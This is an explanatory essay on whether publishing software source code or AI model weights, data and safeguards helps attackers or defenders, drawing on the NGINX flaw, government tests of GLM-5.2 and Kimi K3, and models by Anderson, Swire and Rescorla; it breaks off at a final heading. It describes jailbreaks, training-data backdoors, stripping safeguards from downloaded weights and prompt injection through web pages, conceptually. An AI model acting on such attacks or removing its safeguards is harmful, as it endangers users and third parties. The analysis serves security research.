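# Does making an AI system's internals public improve or worsen its security?

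## What can be made public, and whose security is at stake

The internals of a computer system are everything behind its normal interface, such as the source code of a program or the weights, training data and safeguards of an AI model. Publishing them shows the system's flaws to people who would fix them and to people who would exploit them. Programmers and security researchers have argued for decades over which effect is larger, mostly about ordinary software. The argument has reopened over AI models because some companies let anyone download their models and others do not. Two cases from 2026 suggest that an answer for ordinary software may not apply to AI models.

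NGINX is a web server, a program that sends web pages to browsers. About a third of the world's websites use it, according to SC Media's *Critical bug in F5 NGINX actively exploited*, and anyone can read the source code of its free version. On April 21, 2026, the security company depthfirst told F5, which maintains NGINX, about a serious flaw that had been in that code since 2008 (webhosting.today, 2026). F5 published a fix on May 13, and servers with the fix installed were no longer vulnerable to this flaw. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by May 16, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)*, when about 5.7 million servers on the open internet ran a version that might contain it. Probably far fewer were set up in a way that made an attack possible.

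GLM-5.2 is a language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for download on June 16, 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates it as probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI adds that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Z.ai can train a more cautious successor, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to switch to the new model.

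### What there is to publish

Source code is the text that programmers write and a machine translates into a running program. Anyone who has it can search it for errors, correct them and rebuild the program. If the project supports reproducible builds, they can also build the published code and check that the result matches the official program bit for bit, which confirms that the program people are running came from that code. Attackers can still study a program whose source code is secret by feeding it unusual inputs and watching what happens, or by working backwards from the machine code. The code they recover is hard to develop further, but they don't need to do that to find weaknesses.

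Language models have source code too, but most of their behaviour comes from their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's knowledge, copy it, and change it by fine-tuning (training it further). Understanding the weights is much harder. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on transparent language models, points out that nobody can yet trace a clear path from weights to behaviour, the way a programmer can trace a line of code to what it does.

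While a model runs, it computes intermediate numbers between input and output, called internal states or activations. Anyone who has the weights can record them. An auditor might examine them for signs of something missing from the model's answers, and an attacker can use them to guide an attack. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A user or a monitoring program can read this text without special tools, though it may not give the real reasons for the answer. Competitors can also read it and may use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

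Readers can search a model's training data for private information, or for questions from a public test on which the model later did suspiciously well. Deliberate sabotage is harder to find. A few planted documents can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, and Zingg and colleagues judge the training data of leading models too vast for anyone to inspect closely enough to find such documents. The training code is easier to review because it is mostly normal software. But it also shows how the developer filters its data, which helps anyone trying to get something past the filter.

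Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which training builds into the weights, from system-level ones, such as a second program that screens requests and answers on the developer's servers. A person who downloads a model gets only the model-level safeguards and can remove them.

### Degrees of exposure

Most people have only black-box access to the best-known models, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access would also let them inspect the weights and internal states. Between these two levels, a developer can give chosen reviewers more access than the public gets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with closed US models that had their system-level safeguards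 switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. This is a modest form of private access, since switching off a filter does not require handing over any weights.

Zingg and colleagues sorted models by what their developers had published as of October 2026. The table draws its public levels from their classification.

| Degree of exposure | What outsiders have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Inputs and outputs | Anthropic's Claude Fable |
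| Private access | Whatever the developer grants to chosen reviewers | Closed US models in government tests |
| Open weights | The model itself, to run, inspect and alter | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open weights and training code | Also the software that built the model | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open weights and data | Also the material it learned from, but not the training code | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Fully transparent | Weights, data and training code | Ai2's OLMo, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

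They found no notable model with public data or code and secret weights. In practice, then, developers release weights first, and Zingg and colleagues consider weights the component that helps attackers most. Even models in the last row of the table may not be completely public. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 counts as fully transparent although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of its data, and developers often generate part of their training data with closed models. Reasoning traces do not fit on the ladder because a company can show them to customers and keep everything else secret.

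A developer can move down the table at any time. Moving back up does little good once people have copies.

### Whose security

Whether publishing an AI system's internals improves or worsens security can depend on whose security is at stake. At least three parties have something to lose, and publication can help one while hurting another.

The user is the person or organisation that runs the system or relies on it. An attacker might plant instructions on a web page that the user's AI agent will read, or offer a doctored copy of a popular model for download. The developer made the system and risks theft and copying. If it publishes its training data, it also risks lawsuits from people who find their own work in it. Outsiders may never use the system but can still be harmed by it, for example if someone gets a model to explain how to make a weapon and uses the weapon on them.

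With the web server, these interests mostly coincide. Attackers hurt the operator who runs NGINX, so the operator wants the repair, and every installation leaves attackers fewer targets. But in a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, the attacker is the user. Even if every law-abiding user installs a safer version, that protects no one from a person who keeps the old one. Because of this, and because models are hard to repair, Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours the attacker for jailbreaks.

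They base that judgement on other people's research and expect to revisit it as tools improve. It is mainly about harm to outsiders, so it doesn't show that a firm running a downloaded model for its own work is less safe than a firm renting a closed one. Unlike the renter, the firm with the downloaded model can be sure that nobody will quietly swap its model for another or cut off its access.

Trust in the developer is separate from security, which so far has meant how hard it is for someone to make a system do what its owner forbids. Trust concerns whether the developer was honest about what it shipped. An honest developer can release a model that is easy to jailbreak, and a model that resists every outside attacker may have been built to send users' files to its developer without telling them.

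Publishing a model does much less to remove the need for trust than publishing software, where users can read the code and check the build. Training involves enough randomness that a second run on the same data with the same code will almost certainly produce different weights, and few organisations could afford a second run anyway. A user can confirm that a download matches the developer's official file, but has to trust that the file came from the published data and code. Zingg and colleagues describe a possible solution, attested training, in which special hardware signs a record of what went into the training and what came out. So far it works only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the chip maker instead.

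### The life of a vulnerability

A bug is any error that makes a program behave in a way its designers did not intend. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. This definition is wider than the one in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011), which covers only bugs that attackers can directly use to get into a system or network. Language models need the wider definition because people can misuse them without breaking into anything. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes the vulnerability.

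Schryen traces a vulnerability from its injection into the software through discovery and publication to patching. The NGINX flaw, which went through all of these stages, entered the code in 2008, and nobody reported it for eighteen years. Someone may have found it in that time, since a finder can sell the knowledge or keep it instead of telling the maker or the public. What the finder should do is contentious, and researchers have modeled the question formally. depthfirst chose coordinated disclosure, which meant telling F5 privately and publishing 22 days later, once the patch was ready. If attackers had been using the flaw before May 13, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability under attack before its maker has published a patch. depthfirst wrote in *NGINX Rift* that it knew of no such attacks.

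A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. Schryen lists this among the reasons a vendor might prefer not to patch a flaw that nobody has published. Another is that customers bear most of the losses when the software fails. In the NGINX case, depthfirst also released the technical details and a sample exploit as soon as F5 had published. The first recorded attempts to exploit the flaw came three days later. The dates alone cannot show whether the open source code, the patch or the sample exploit helped the attackers most.

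Schryen's cycle ends with the patch, or starts again if the patch introduces a new flaw. But a user is in danger from the time an attacker learns of a flaw until that user installs the patch. After F5 had finished its fix, Debian, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux still had to prepare their own NGINX packages, and several of F5's own products had no fix in their current release line on the day of the announcement. Publishing source code can help attackers or defenders find a flaw sooner, but it doesn't make users install the patch.

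A model's vulnerabilities enter during training and are hard to repair afterward. Zingg and colleagues report that quick repairs, such as fine-tuning a model to forget something, are unreliable and sometimes only make the problem harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the only sure method, and it is expensive. The developer of a closed model can at least add a filter on its own servers, which then applies to every customer automatically. Downloaded models have no established update channel, and a patch may not work on a copy that its user has modified.

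### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour publication often appeal to a rule from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good cipher. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher up for a particular group of correspondents, has to stay secret. Too many people handle a cipher system for its design to stay hidden for long, and replacing the design is slow and costly, while replacing a key is easy.

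People in computer security later turned this into the slogan "no security through obscurity". In the CERIAS essay *Security Through Obscurity*, the computer scientist Gene Spafford accepts some of the blame for spreading the phrase and traces it to Kerckhoffs's narrower point about ciphers.

The principle concerns what designers should assume about the enemy, not whether publishing a design improves it. A cipher that meets the requirement stays just as secure when its design becomes public. One that fails it becomes easier to break as soon as the design is published, and gets stronger only if someone then studies it, reports the weakness and replaces the faulty part.

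Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what would count as the key. An open-weight model has no key, because the developer publishes the safeguards as part of the model and anyone who downloads them can edit them. A closed model depends on keeping its weights secret, but they are enormous and expensive to replace. Kerckhoffs would have disliked relying on such a secret, since a company cannot simply issue new weights after a leak. The principle is therefore a reason not to rely on secrecy to protect a closed model, but it does not show that an open model is safe.

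### Two slogans

The best-known case for openness comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He also put it more carefully: with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone, though not necessarily the same person. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told him that finding a problem is usually harder than fixing it.

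Raymond was writing about bugs of every kind, and his evidence was that Linux ran reliably. Users notice most bugs and complain about them, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, and someone who goes looking for it may want to keep it secret.

Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, replied in 2000 with a question that Schryen quotes: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" The excerpt in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source* says that attackers were the first to discover many holes in open software, and that defenders learned of them only from tools left on compromised computers. Levy also described how Trusted Information Systems gave customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall, expecting them to check it, but very few ever sent anything back. Gauntlet is a weaker example than it sounds, since paying customers are a small group with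 little reason to audit a supplier for free. However, eWeek's *How Closely Is Open Source Code Examined?* describes a later project, Sardonix, which was set up to organise security reviews of open-source programs and lost its funding after nobody turned up to do them.

The two slogans are easier to reconcile than their use in debate suggests. Raymond's applies only when there are *enough* eyeballs, and Levy doubted that there were. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the same distinction two decades later in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020), noting that the availability of open code for evaluation does not mean anyone has evaluated it.

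The NGINX flaw partly supports both men's views. NGINX is one of the world's most widely used servers, and its code was public for eighteen years without anyone reporting the flaw. depthfirst's AI system then found it, autonomously according to depthfirst. Similar software could do the code reading that Levy found missing, for attackers as well as defenders.

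## When theory says disclosure helps the defender

Publishing source code helps both defenders and attackers find flaws faster. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. After some readers concluded that openness never matters, Anderson replied in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that real systems depart from the ideal conditions in important ways, and that people should argue about those departures.

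### Anderson's tie

Anderson started from a rule of thumb in safety-critical engineering that engineers must test a large system for at least 100,000 hours if it is to run that long between failures. Testers find the easy flaws first, and each remaining flaw takes longer to find than the last.

Suppose a tester with the source code finds flaw i at an average rate of θᵢ per day, so that a flaw with θᵢ = 0.01 takes about 100 days to find. (Anderson writes Eᵢ for this rate.) The chance that the flaw is still undiscovered after t days is exp(−θᵢt). If testers remove every flaw they find, an attacker with the same access finds some remaining flaw at the rate

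Σ θᵢ · exp(−θᵢt) ≈ K/t

where the sum runs over all the flaws and K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Anderson's main equations leave out the θᵢ in front of the exponential, but the integral in his appendix has it, and the result depends on it.

The K/t rate comes from the mix of easy and hard flaws. After t days, testers have removed most of the flaws that take much less than t days to find, and attackers rarely find those that take much longer, so most of the danger comes from flaws that take roughly t days. Suppose the code has as many flaws that take 10 to 100 days as flaws that take 100 to 1,000 days, and so on. Then about the same number always lie near t, and each adds about 1/t to the attacker's rate. The density of flaws at rate θ is then K/θ, and integrating θ · (K/θ) · exp(−θt) over all θ gives K/t.

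Now suppose the owner keeps the code secret, and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find for testers and attackers alike. Each θᵢ becomes θᵢ/λ, and the attacker's rate is

Σ (θᵢ/λ) · exp(−θᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as before. Attackers search λ times more slowly, but testers have also removed fewer flaws, so there is more left to find. For mature software Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5, though its size makes no difference here.

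The proof depends on four conditions. The system must have enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and defenders must fix them immediately. Anderson compares his result to the economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. In practice, small differences in auction rules cost some European governments large sums when they sold radio spectrum to phone companies. The theorem helped economists work out which conditions had failed.

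### Breaking the tie

A software company can give its own testers the source code and withhold it from everyone else. The testers then work at full speed while attackers are λ times slower, and the attackers' rate falls to K/(λt). An open system lets attackers work at full speed too, but it may attract more reviewers. If it gets N times as much review as the closed system, the attackers' rate is K/(Nt). Disclosure therefore helps the defender when N is greater than λ.

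The table takes K = 1, t = 1,000 days and λ = 10.

| System | Attacker's rate | Finds per day | Average search for one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no extra review | K/t | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Open, 3 times the review | K/(3t) | 0.00033 | 3,000 days |
| Closed, in-house testers have the source | K/(10t) | 0.0001 | 10,000 days |
| Open, 30 times the review | K/(30t) | 0.000033 | 30,000 days |

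N measures the review that people actually do. Levy made this point about public code that nobody reads. The rates are for a single attacker, so if publication also doubles the number of attackers, N has to exceed 2λ.

The closed system's advantage shrinks if outsiders do most of the testing. Commercial software is usually tested in-house first, then by beta testers who can't see the source. If the in-house team puts in a days of work and the beta testers b days, the attacker's rate is K/(λa + b). Suppose fifty employees test for 100 days and λ is as high as 100. Their 5,000 days of work count as 500,000 in the formula, but 20,000 beta testers match that in 25 days. After that, beta testing contributes more to the total than in-house testing, and in the long run the closed system is hardly better than an open one with the same amount of testing.

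Anderson lists many other factors that can break the tie, some in favor of disclosure and some against it. Programmers may write more carefully when they know strangers will read their code, which lowers K. Paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

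Flaws may also be related, so that one discovery leads to others. The security processors that protect cash-machine PINs had a fairly obscure design, and for some twenty years few people outside the payment industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and a few years later Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. The obscurity of the design had delayed both the attacks and the scrutiny that might have improved it.

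### When defenders cannot fix what they find

The tie also depends on defenders removing every flaw they find. The following extension drops that assumption; it is made here and is not part of Anderson's work. Suppose defenders can remove only a share p of the flaws they discover. The others stay in the system however often testers run into them, and the attacker's rate becomes

(1 − p) · Σθᵢ + p · K/t

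More testing shrinks only the second term. The first term is a floor, and no amount of review gets the rate below it.

This example keeps K = 1, t = 1,000 and λ = 10 and sets Σθᵢ = 0.1, so an attacker would find a flaw in the untested system about every ten days. If defenders can fix 90% of flaws, the open system's rate after 1,000 days is 0.0109. Thirty times as much review lowers it by only 8%, to 0.01003. The closed system with in-house testers has a rate of 0.00109. With these numbers, the open system could match the closed one only if defenders could fix about 99.9% of the flaws, even with unlimited review.

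When nobody can fix the flaws, secrecy helps even if it slows testers as much as attackers. In Anderson's version, slower testing left more flaws behind, which cancelled the benefit of slowing attackers. Unfixable flaws remain however fast testers work, so here secrecy slows attackers without leaving more flaws behind.

This matters for language models because they are hard to repair. If someone keeps an old copy of a model to misuse it, p is effectively zero, no matter how many flaws reviewers find.

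The benefit of secrecy depends on λ. If attackers with black-box access get almost as far as attackers with the weights, λ is close to 1 and secrecy helps little. Zingg and colleagues report that black-box attacks on language models already have high success rates in many cases, although they expect greater transparency to make attacks easier or more successful.

### How much an attacker learns from each attempt

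Anderson's λ is a single number for how much secrecy slows people down. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain when secrecy works at all. In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, he imagines a path with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder but is much less likely to catch the second, because an intruder who survives can walk around it next time and tell everyone else where it is.

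In the full version of his argument, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire says the value of hiding defences depends on how many attempts attackers can make, how much they learn from each one and how well they share what they learn. When all three are low, as with a single raid on a military base, secrecy works well. When they are high, attackers will soon discover the defences anyway, so publishing them reveals little. Swire put firewalls, mass-market software and encryption in this second group.

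He made an exception for surveillance. Intruders can see a pit once someone has fallen into it, but they may never notice a hidden camera, so they learn little about it from repeated attempts. A defender can also keep moving the pits, so that every attempt is like the first.

Swire then compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It mainly helps defenders in what he calls the open source case, but mainly helps attackers in the military case, because commanders can privately tell their own troops about a weakness and order them to fix it. Disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many unconnected users whom nobody can warn privately or order to install a repair.

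Practitioners attacked the paper as soon as Swire announced it. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He objected to an example in which a program freezes when someone tampers with it, because an attacker with a copy can run the program again. Swire answered that this was his point, since the number of attempts was one of his variables. Aitel replied that by "attack" he meant studying a program on his own machine, where he could undo any damage and start again, while Swire meant breaking into someone else's system.

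Aitel's objection weakens Swire's example more than his model, because the model's variables also imply that secrecy is a weak defence when attackers can experiment freely on their own copy. Aitel allowed one main exception, web applications, where attackers have to probe a program running on someone else's computer. The same is true of a closed AI model on its developer's servers. The developer can record attempts, suspend accounts and change its filters between attempts, whereas a person who downloads the weights can experiment in private without limit. Swire's model therefore supports secrecy more strongly for hosted AI models than it did for the boxed software of 2004.

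In the blog post *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack argued that defenders can rarely tell how much attackers are learning, and that those who underestimate it will rely on secrets that attackers already know. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. David Byrden (2004) complained that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, even though cryptographers routinely publish an algorithm and keep only the keys secret.

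### Would anyone else have found the flaw?

In theory, openness helps because friendly readers report flaws and developers fix them. But a public fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install the fix. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla asked whether routinely searching for flaws reduces break-ins at all.

Imagine a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, attackers learn of it when the fix comes out and do an amount of harm B to users who have not yet installed it. If she keeps quiet, there is some chance r that an attacker finds the flaw independently. That attacker does harm A in secret, then the flaw becomes public and harm B follows as well. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

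r · (A + B) > B

If secret exploitation of a flaw does a quarter as much harm as exploitation after the flaw becomes public, disclosure reduces expected harm only when the chance of rediscovery, r, is above 80%. The threshold is this high even though Rescorla biased the rule in favour of disclosure by assuming that only attackers rediscover flaws.

He had no direct measurement of r, so he looked for signs that software was running out of flaws. If a program contains a vast number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one, but a defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that particular flaw. In such a system, testing barely reduces the number of flaws, and Anderson's K/t no longer applies.

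Rescorla analysed 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database, along with the records of four operating systems, and found little sign that discoveries were slowing. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years, but he acknowledged that the supply might not have been shrinking at all. He warned that the data were poor and that his argument did not cover research into new kinds of flaw. He added that the balance might change if a company could fix flaws without revealing them, which closed software might allow but open software generally does not.

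Critics disputed the low value of r. On a cryptography mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment traced 39 vulnerabilities in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, to the dates when programmers had introduced them. He reports fitting ten statistical models to the monthly counts. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the flaws were running out, with about 4 remaining by one estimate and about 11 by the other. OpenBSD was a favourable case because its developers searched for flaws unusually hard. Ozment's later work with more data still found a decline, but it was slower and began later.

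His evidence on rediscovery comes from 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. Of these, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder had to report the flaw before Microsoft produced a patch, which usually took less than three months.

Ozment's figure of 7.7% is too high to fit Rescorla's suggestion that r might be vanishingly small, but it doesn't meet his condition for disclosure. At that rate, the secret harm would have to be twelve times the public harm. However, a flaw that nobody reports can be rediscovered for years. If 7.7% of flaws were rediscovered every three months, nearly half would be rediscovered within two years. Ozment also counted people who reported flaws to Microsoft, and nobody knows whether attackers find the same flaws at the same rate.

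Ozment suggested that people who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws. The discovery of the NGINX flaw suggests that attackers and defenders could now run similar AI systems over the same public code. If they do, r may be well above what he measured. That strengthens the case for reporting flaws in software that users can patch.

### Where language models differ

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied this kind of reasoning to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They argue that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence exists and whether others would discover the same thing independently. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they warn that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". Their warning means that someone has to check these factors separately for AI,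 not that AI publications favour attackers.

Zingg and colleagues identify four ways language models differ from software: models are hard to reproduce, interpret and patch, and their flaws can harm people who don't use them. The researchers consider what users could do with a published model, regardless of how many would try, so their case against openness doesn't depend on a shortage of volunteers.

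The difficulty of reproducing a model makes openness a weaker check on a dishonest developer. It has little to do with Anderson's race between testers and attackers, because it does not make an honest developer's model easier to attack.

Because model weights are hard to interpret, reviewers struggle to find flaws in them, and Zingg and colleagues point out that a saboteur may also find it hard to plant a flaw with a predictable effect. With jailbreaks, this difficulty seems to hinder developers more than attackers. An attacker can see at once whether an input works without knowing why, but knowing why would greatly help a developer fix the underlying weakness. Better tools for interpreting models could narrow this gap. The difficulty also doesn't extend to the ordinary code that developers publish with their models, which reviewers can read. Researchers have found malicious code packaged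 with some models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

Flaws in ordinary software can also harm third parties, since attackers often use one hijacked computer to attack others. But the owner of the hijacked computer usually wants it back, and a software maker can show warnings or make the program refuse to run until the owner installs a patch. These measures don't work on someone who is deliberately misusing a model. Zingg and colleagues add that finding a flaw in a language model is currently mostly a matter of using enough computing power, and that attackers may have more reason than defenders to use it because they benefit directly. This guess about incentives is plausible, but they don't measure how much computing power either side uses.

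The argument is strong for jailbreaks but much weaker when the victim is the user. A company whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page has a strong incentive to fix the problem. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the company can add its own filter or fine-tune the model to resist such attacks. These repairs are imperfect, but they raise p for that company, and public research on the model may help the company make them.

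The difficulty of patching is the most serious of the four differences, because finding a flaw improves security only if the flaw can then be fixed. A software patch often changes only a few lines of code. But a language model can produce unsafe answers even when its training data was harmless, so Zingg and colleagues doubt that any amount of retraining could guarantee safe ones. They conclude that developers should assume attackers will tamper with a model and test it accordingly before release.

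The weights of closed models are just as hard to repair, but their developers can still update the filters on their servers. Flaws that researchers find in open-weight models can help them do this, and Zingg and colleagues credit such research with much of what is known about the security of language models, including closed ones. Some of the benefit of publishing a model's weights may therefore go to users of closed models.

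Those filters stay in place if a developer publishes only its training data. Attackers may learn something from the data, but the developer can still respond to what they do with it.

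## Records of flaws and patches in open and closed software

In Anderson's model, publishing code improves security when it brings enough extra review and defenders fix what the reviewers find. Ordinary software has long records of flaws and fixes. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a number to each flaw that someone reports to it and makes public. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds the affected products and a severity score from 0 to 10. Researchers have used these records to ask whether open code has fewer vulnerabilities than closed code, and whether open projects fix theirs faster. The two answers may differ, since a program can have many flaws but developers who fix them within days.

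### Seventeen packages

Schryen's 2011 article compares eight open and nine closed software packages. He chose widely used programs, because little-used ones have too few recorded flaws to analyse, and made sure that the open and closed programs did the same jobs, so that he could compare programs of the same type. They include desktop operating systems, browsers, email programs and office suites, as well as web servers and databases. He left out Windows Vista because its record was too short. For each package, he took the flaws that the NVD listed at the end of January 2009 and checked by hand which versions they affected.

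In Schryen's sample, flaws in open software were slightly less severe than those in closed software. He took the median severity score of each package's flaws, and the median of these was 5.7 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones. If there were no real difference between the two groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.11), so he did not count it as significant. The share of flaws scoring 7 or more was also lower for open packages, at 30% against 46%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.06). With only seventeen packages, such tests can detect only large differences, so the result is as compatible with a modest advantage for open software as with none.

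He then searched vendors' sites, security bulletins and other databases for patches. By the end of February 2009, the median open package had 17.6% of its published flaws unpatched, compared with 30.4% for the median closed package. For four kinds of program, he had exactly one open package and one closed package.

| Kind of program | Closed package | Published flaws | Unpatched | Open package | Published flaws | Unpatched |
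|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 66% | Firefox 2 | 167 | 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 65% | Thunderbird 1 | 110 | 5% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 83 | 48% | Apache 2 | 80 | 26% |
| Office suite | Office 2003 | 99 | 4% | OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 21% |

Microsoft made all four closed programs in the table, and their shares of unpatched flaws ranged from 4% for Office 2003 to 66% for Internet Explorer 7. It also made two of the other five closed packages, Windows 2000 and Windows XP, each with about 30% unpatched. The Windows 2000 figure, 30.4%, is the median for closed packages. Apple's Mac OS X (7%) and Oracle's database (13%) both had a lower share of unpatched flaws than the median open package.

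Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more for patching than whether its code is open. Microsoft, for example, seems to have focused on the worst flaws. The flaws it patched in Internet Explorer 7 had a median severity of 9.3, compared with 5.0 for those it left unpatched, so the 66% figure makes its neglect look worse than it was.

He did write that open development "seems to prevent 'extremely bad' patching behavior". No open package had much more than a quarter of its flaws unpatched. The effect is plausible because outsiders can write a missing patch for an open program. But the three worst cases all came from Microsoft, so they may reflect that company's priorities at the time more than the effects of closed code.

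One of the figures for open software is doubtful too. Schryen lists 79 of Red Hat Linux's 264 flaws as unpatched but gives the share as 14.77%, which would be 39 flaws. If 79 is correct, 30% of Red Hat's flaws were unpatched, and the median for open software rises to about 21%. That is still below the median for closed software, but Red Hat would be about as slow to patch as Windows.

### What a count of flaws measures

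Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out six days apart in October 2006. By early 2009, Firefox had more than twice as many published flaws. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), an earlier paper on the same seventeen packages, reports that new flaws appeared at shorter intervals in the open packages in half of the cases and that there was no difference in the others. Taken at face value, these results mean open software is no safer than closed software and often less safe.

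Counts of published flaws include only those that somebody looked for, found and chose to report. Popular programs attract more searchers and large programs contain more code to search, but Schryen lacked reliable figures to correct for either. In his data, the total number of published flaws grew at a steady rate for 12 of the 17 packages. This is consistent with Rescorla's suspicion that the supply of undiscovered flaws barely shrinks, but it could also happen if a growing number of researchers were searching a shrinking supply.

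Vendors also differ in what they report. A closed vendor that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it in the next release without telling anyone. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that no rule requires vendors to request CVE numbers for flaws they find themselves, and warn against measuring security by CVE counts alone. Open projects also sometimes fix flaws without announcing them, but anyone can read the changed code.

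Even an open-source vendor's count of flaws depends on how it records them. Mozilla used to group the flaws its own staff found in Firefox. In April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, three CVE numbers in Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Later that year, Mozilla switched to a separate advisory for each bug. Someone comparing CVE counts before and after the switch could easily mistake the change in recording for a sudden, sharp decline in Firefox's security.

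Another way to compare open and closed code is to measure how long it takes after a new version comes out for its first exploitable flaw to become public. Clark, Frei and colleagues measured this for 700 releases of 38 popular programs in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there, but security flaws mostly followed the opposite pattern. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the gap between the first and the second. Clark and colleagues call the wait before the first flaw a honeymoon and think it lasts until attackers have become familiar with the program. Versions that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, even though years of use should have removed the easiest flaws from that code.

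The median honeymoon was 115 days for open software and 98 for closed software, which is surprising if source code gives attackers a head start. Popularity affects how long it takes for the first flaw to be found, so Clark and colleagues also divided the honeymoon by the gap between the first and second flaws. By that ratio, closed software had the longer honeymoon, at 1.48 against 1.23. The two measures differ on which kind of software does better, but both make it hard to argue that publishing source code immediately leads to many attacks on new versions.

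### How long flaws last in open code

Reviewers can be slow to find flaws even when the code is public. Schryen cites a study of OpenBSD by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, in which flaws in the system's original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. To him, this seems to refute Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." According to Clark and colleagues, 61% of the original code was still in use fifteen releases and 7.5 years later, and 62% of all flaws came from it.

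OpenBSD is a single project. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), collected fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open projects, from the Linux kernel to add-ons with a hundred lines of code. Because they could not work out by hand when each flaw had entered the code, they looked up when the lines that each fix changed or deleted had last been edited. A flaw is usually at least as old as that edit, so their estimates of the flaws' ages are lower bounds.

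In half of the projects, the median flaw had lasted more than 438 days. A third of all the flaws had lasted more than three years, and one in Kerberos, a login system, had lasted over 21 years. Flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database query lasted a median of 230 days, compared with 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. More severe flaws did not last a noticeably shorter time.

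These lifetimes support Levy's doubt that people were reading the code. They are probably underestimates, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. But they don't show that flaws last longer in open code than in closed code. Researchers need a program's source history to date its flaws, and outsiders can't see that history for closed programs.

### From disclosure to fix

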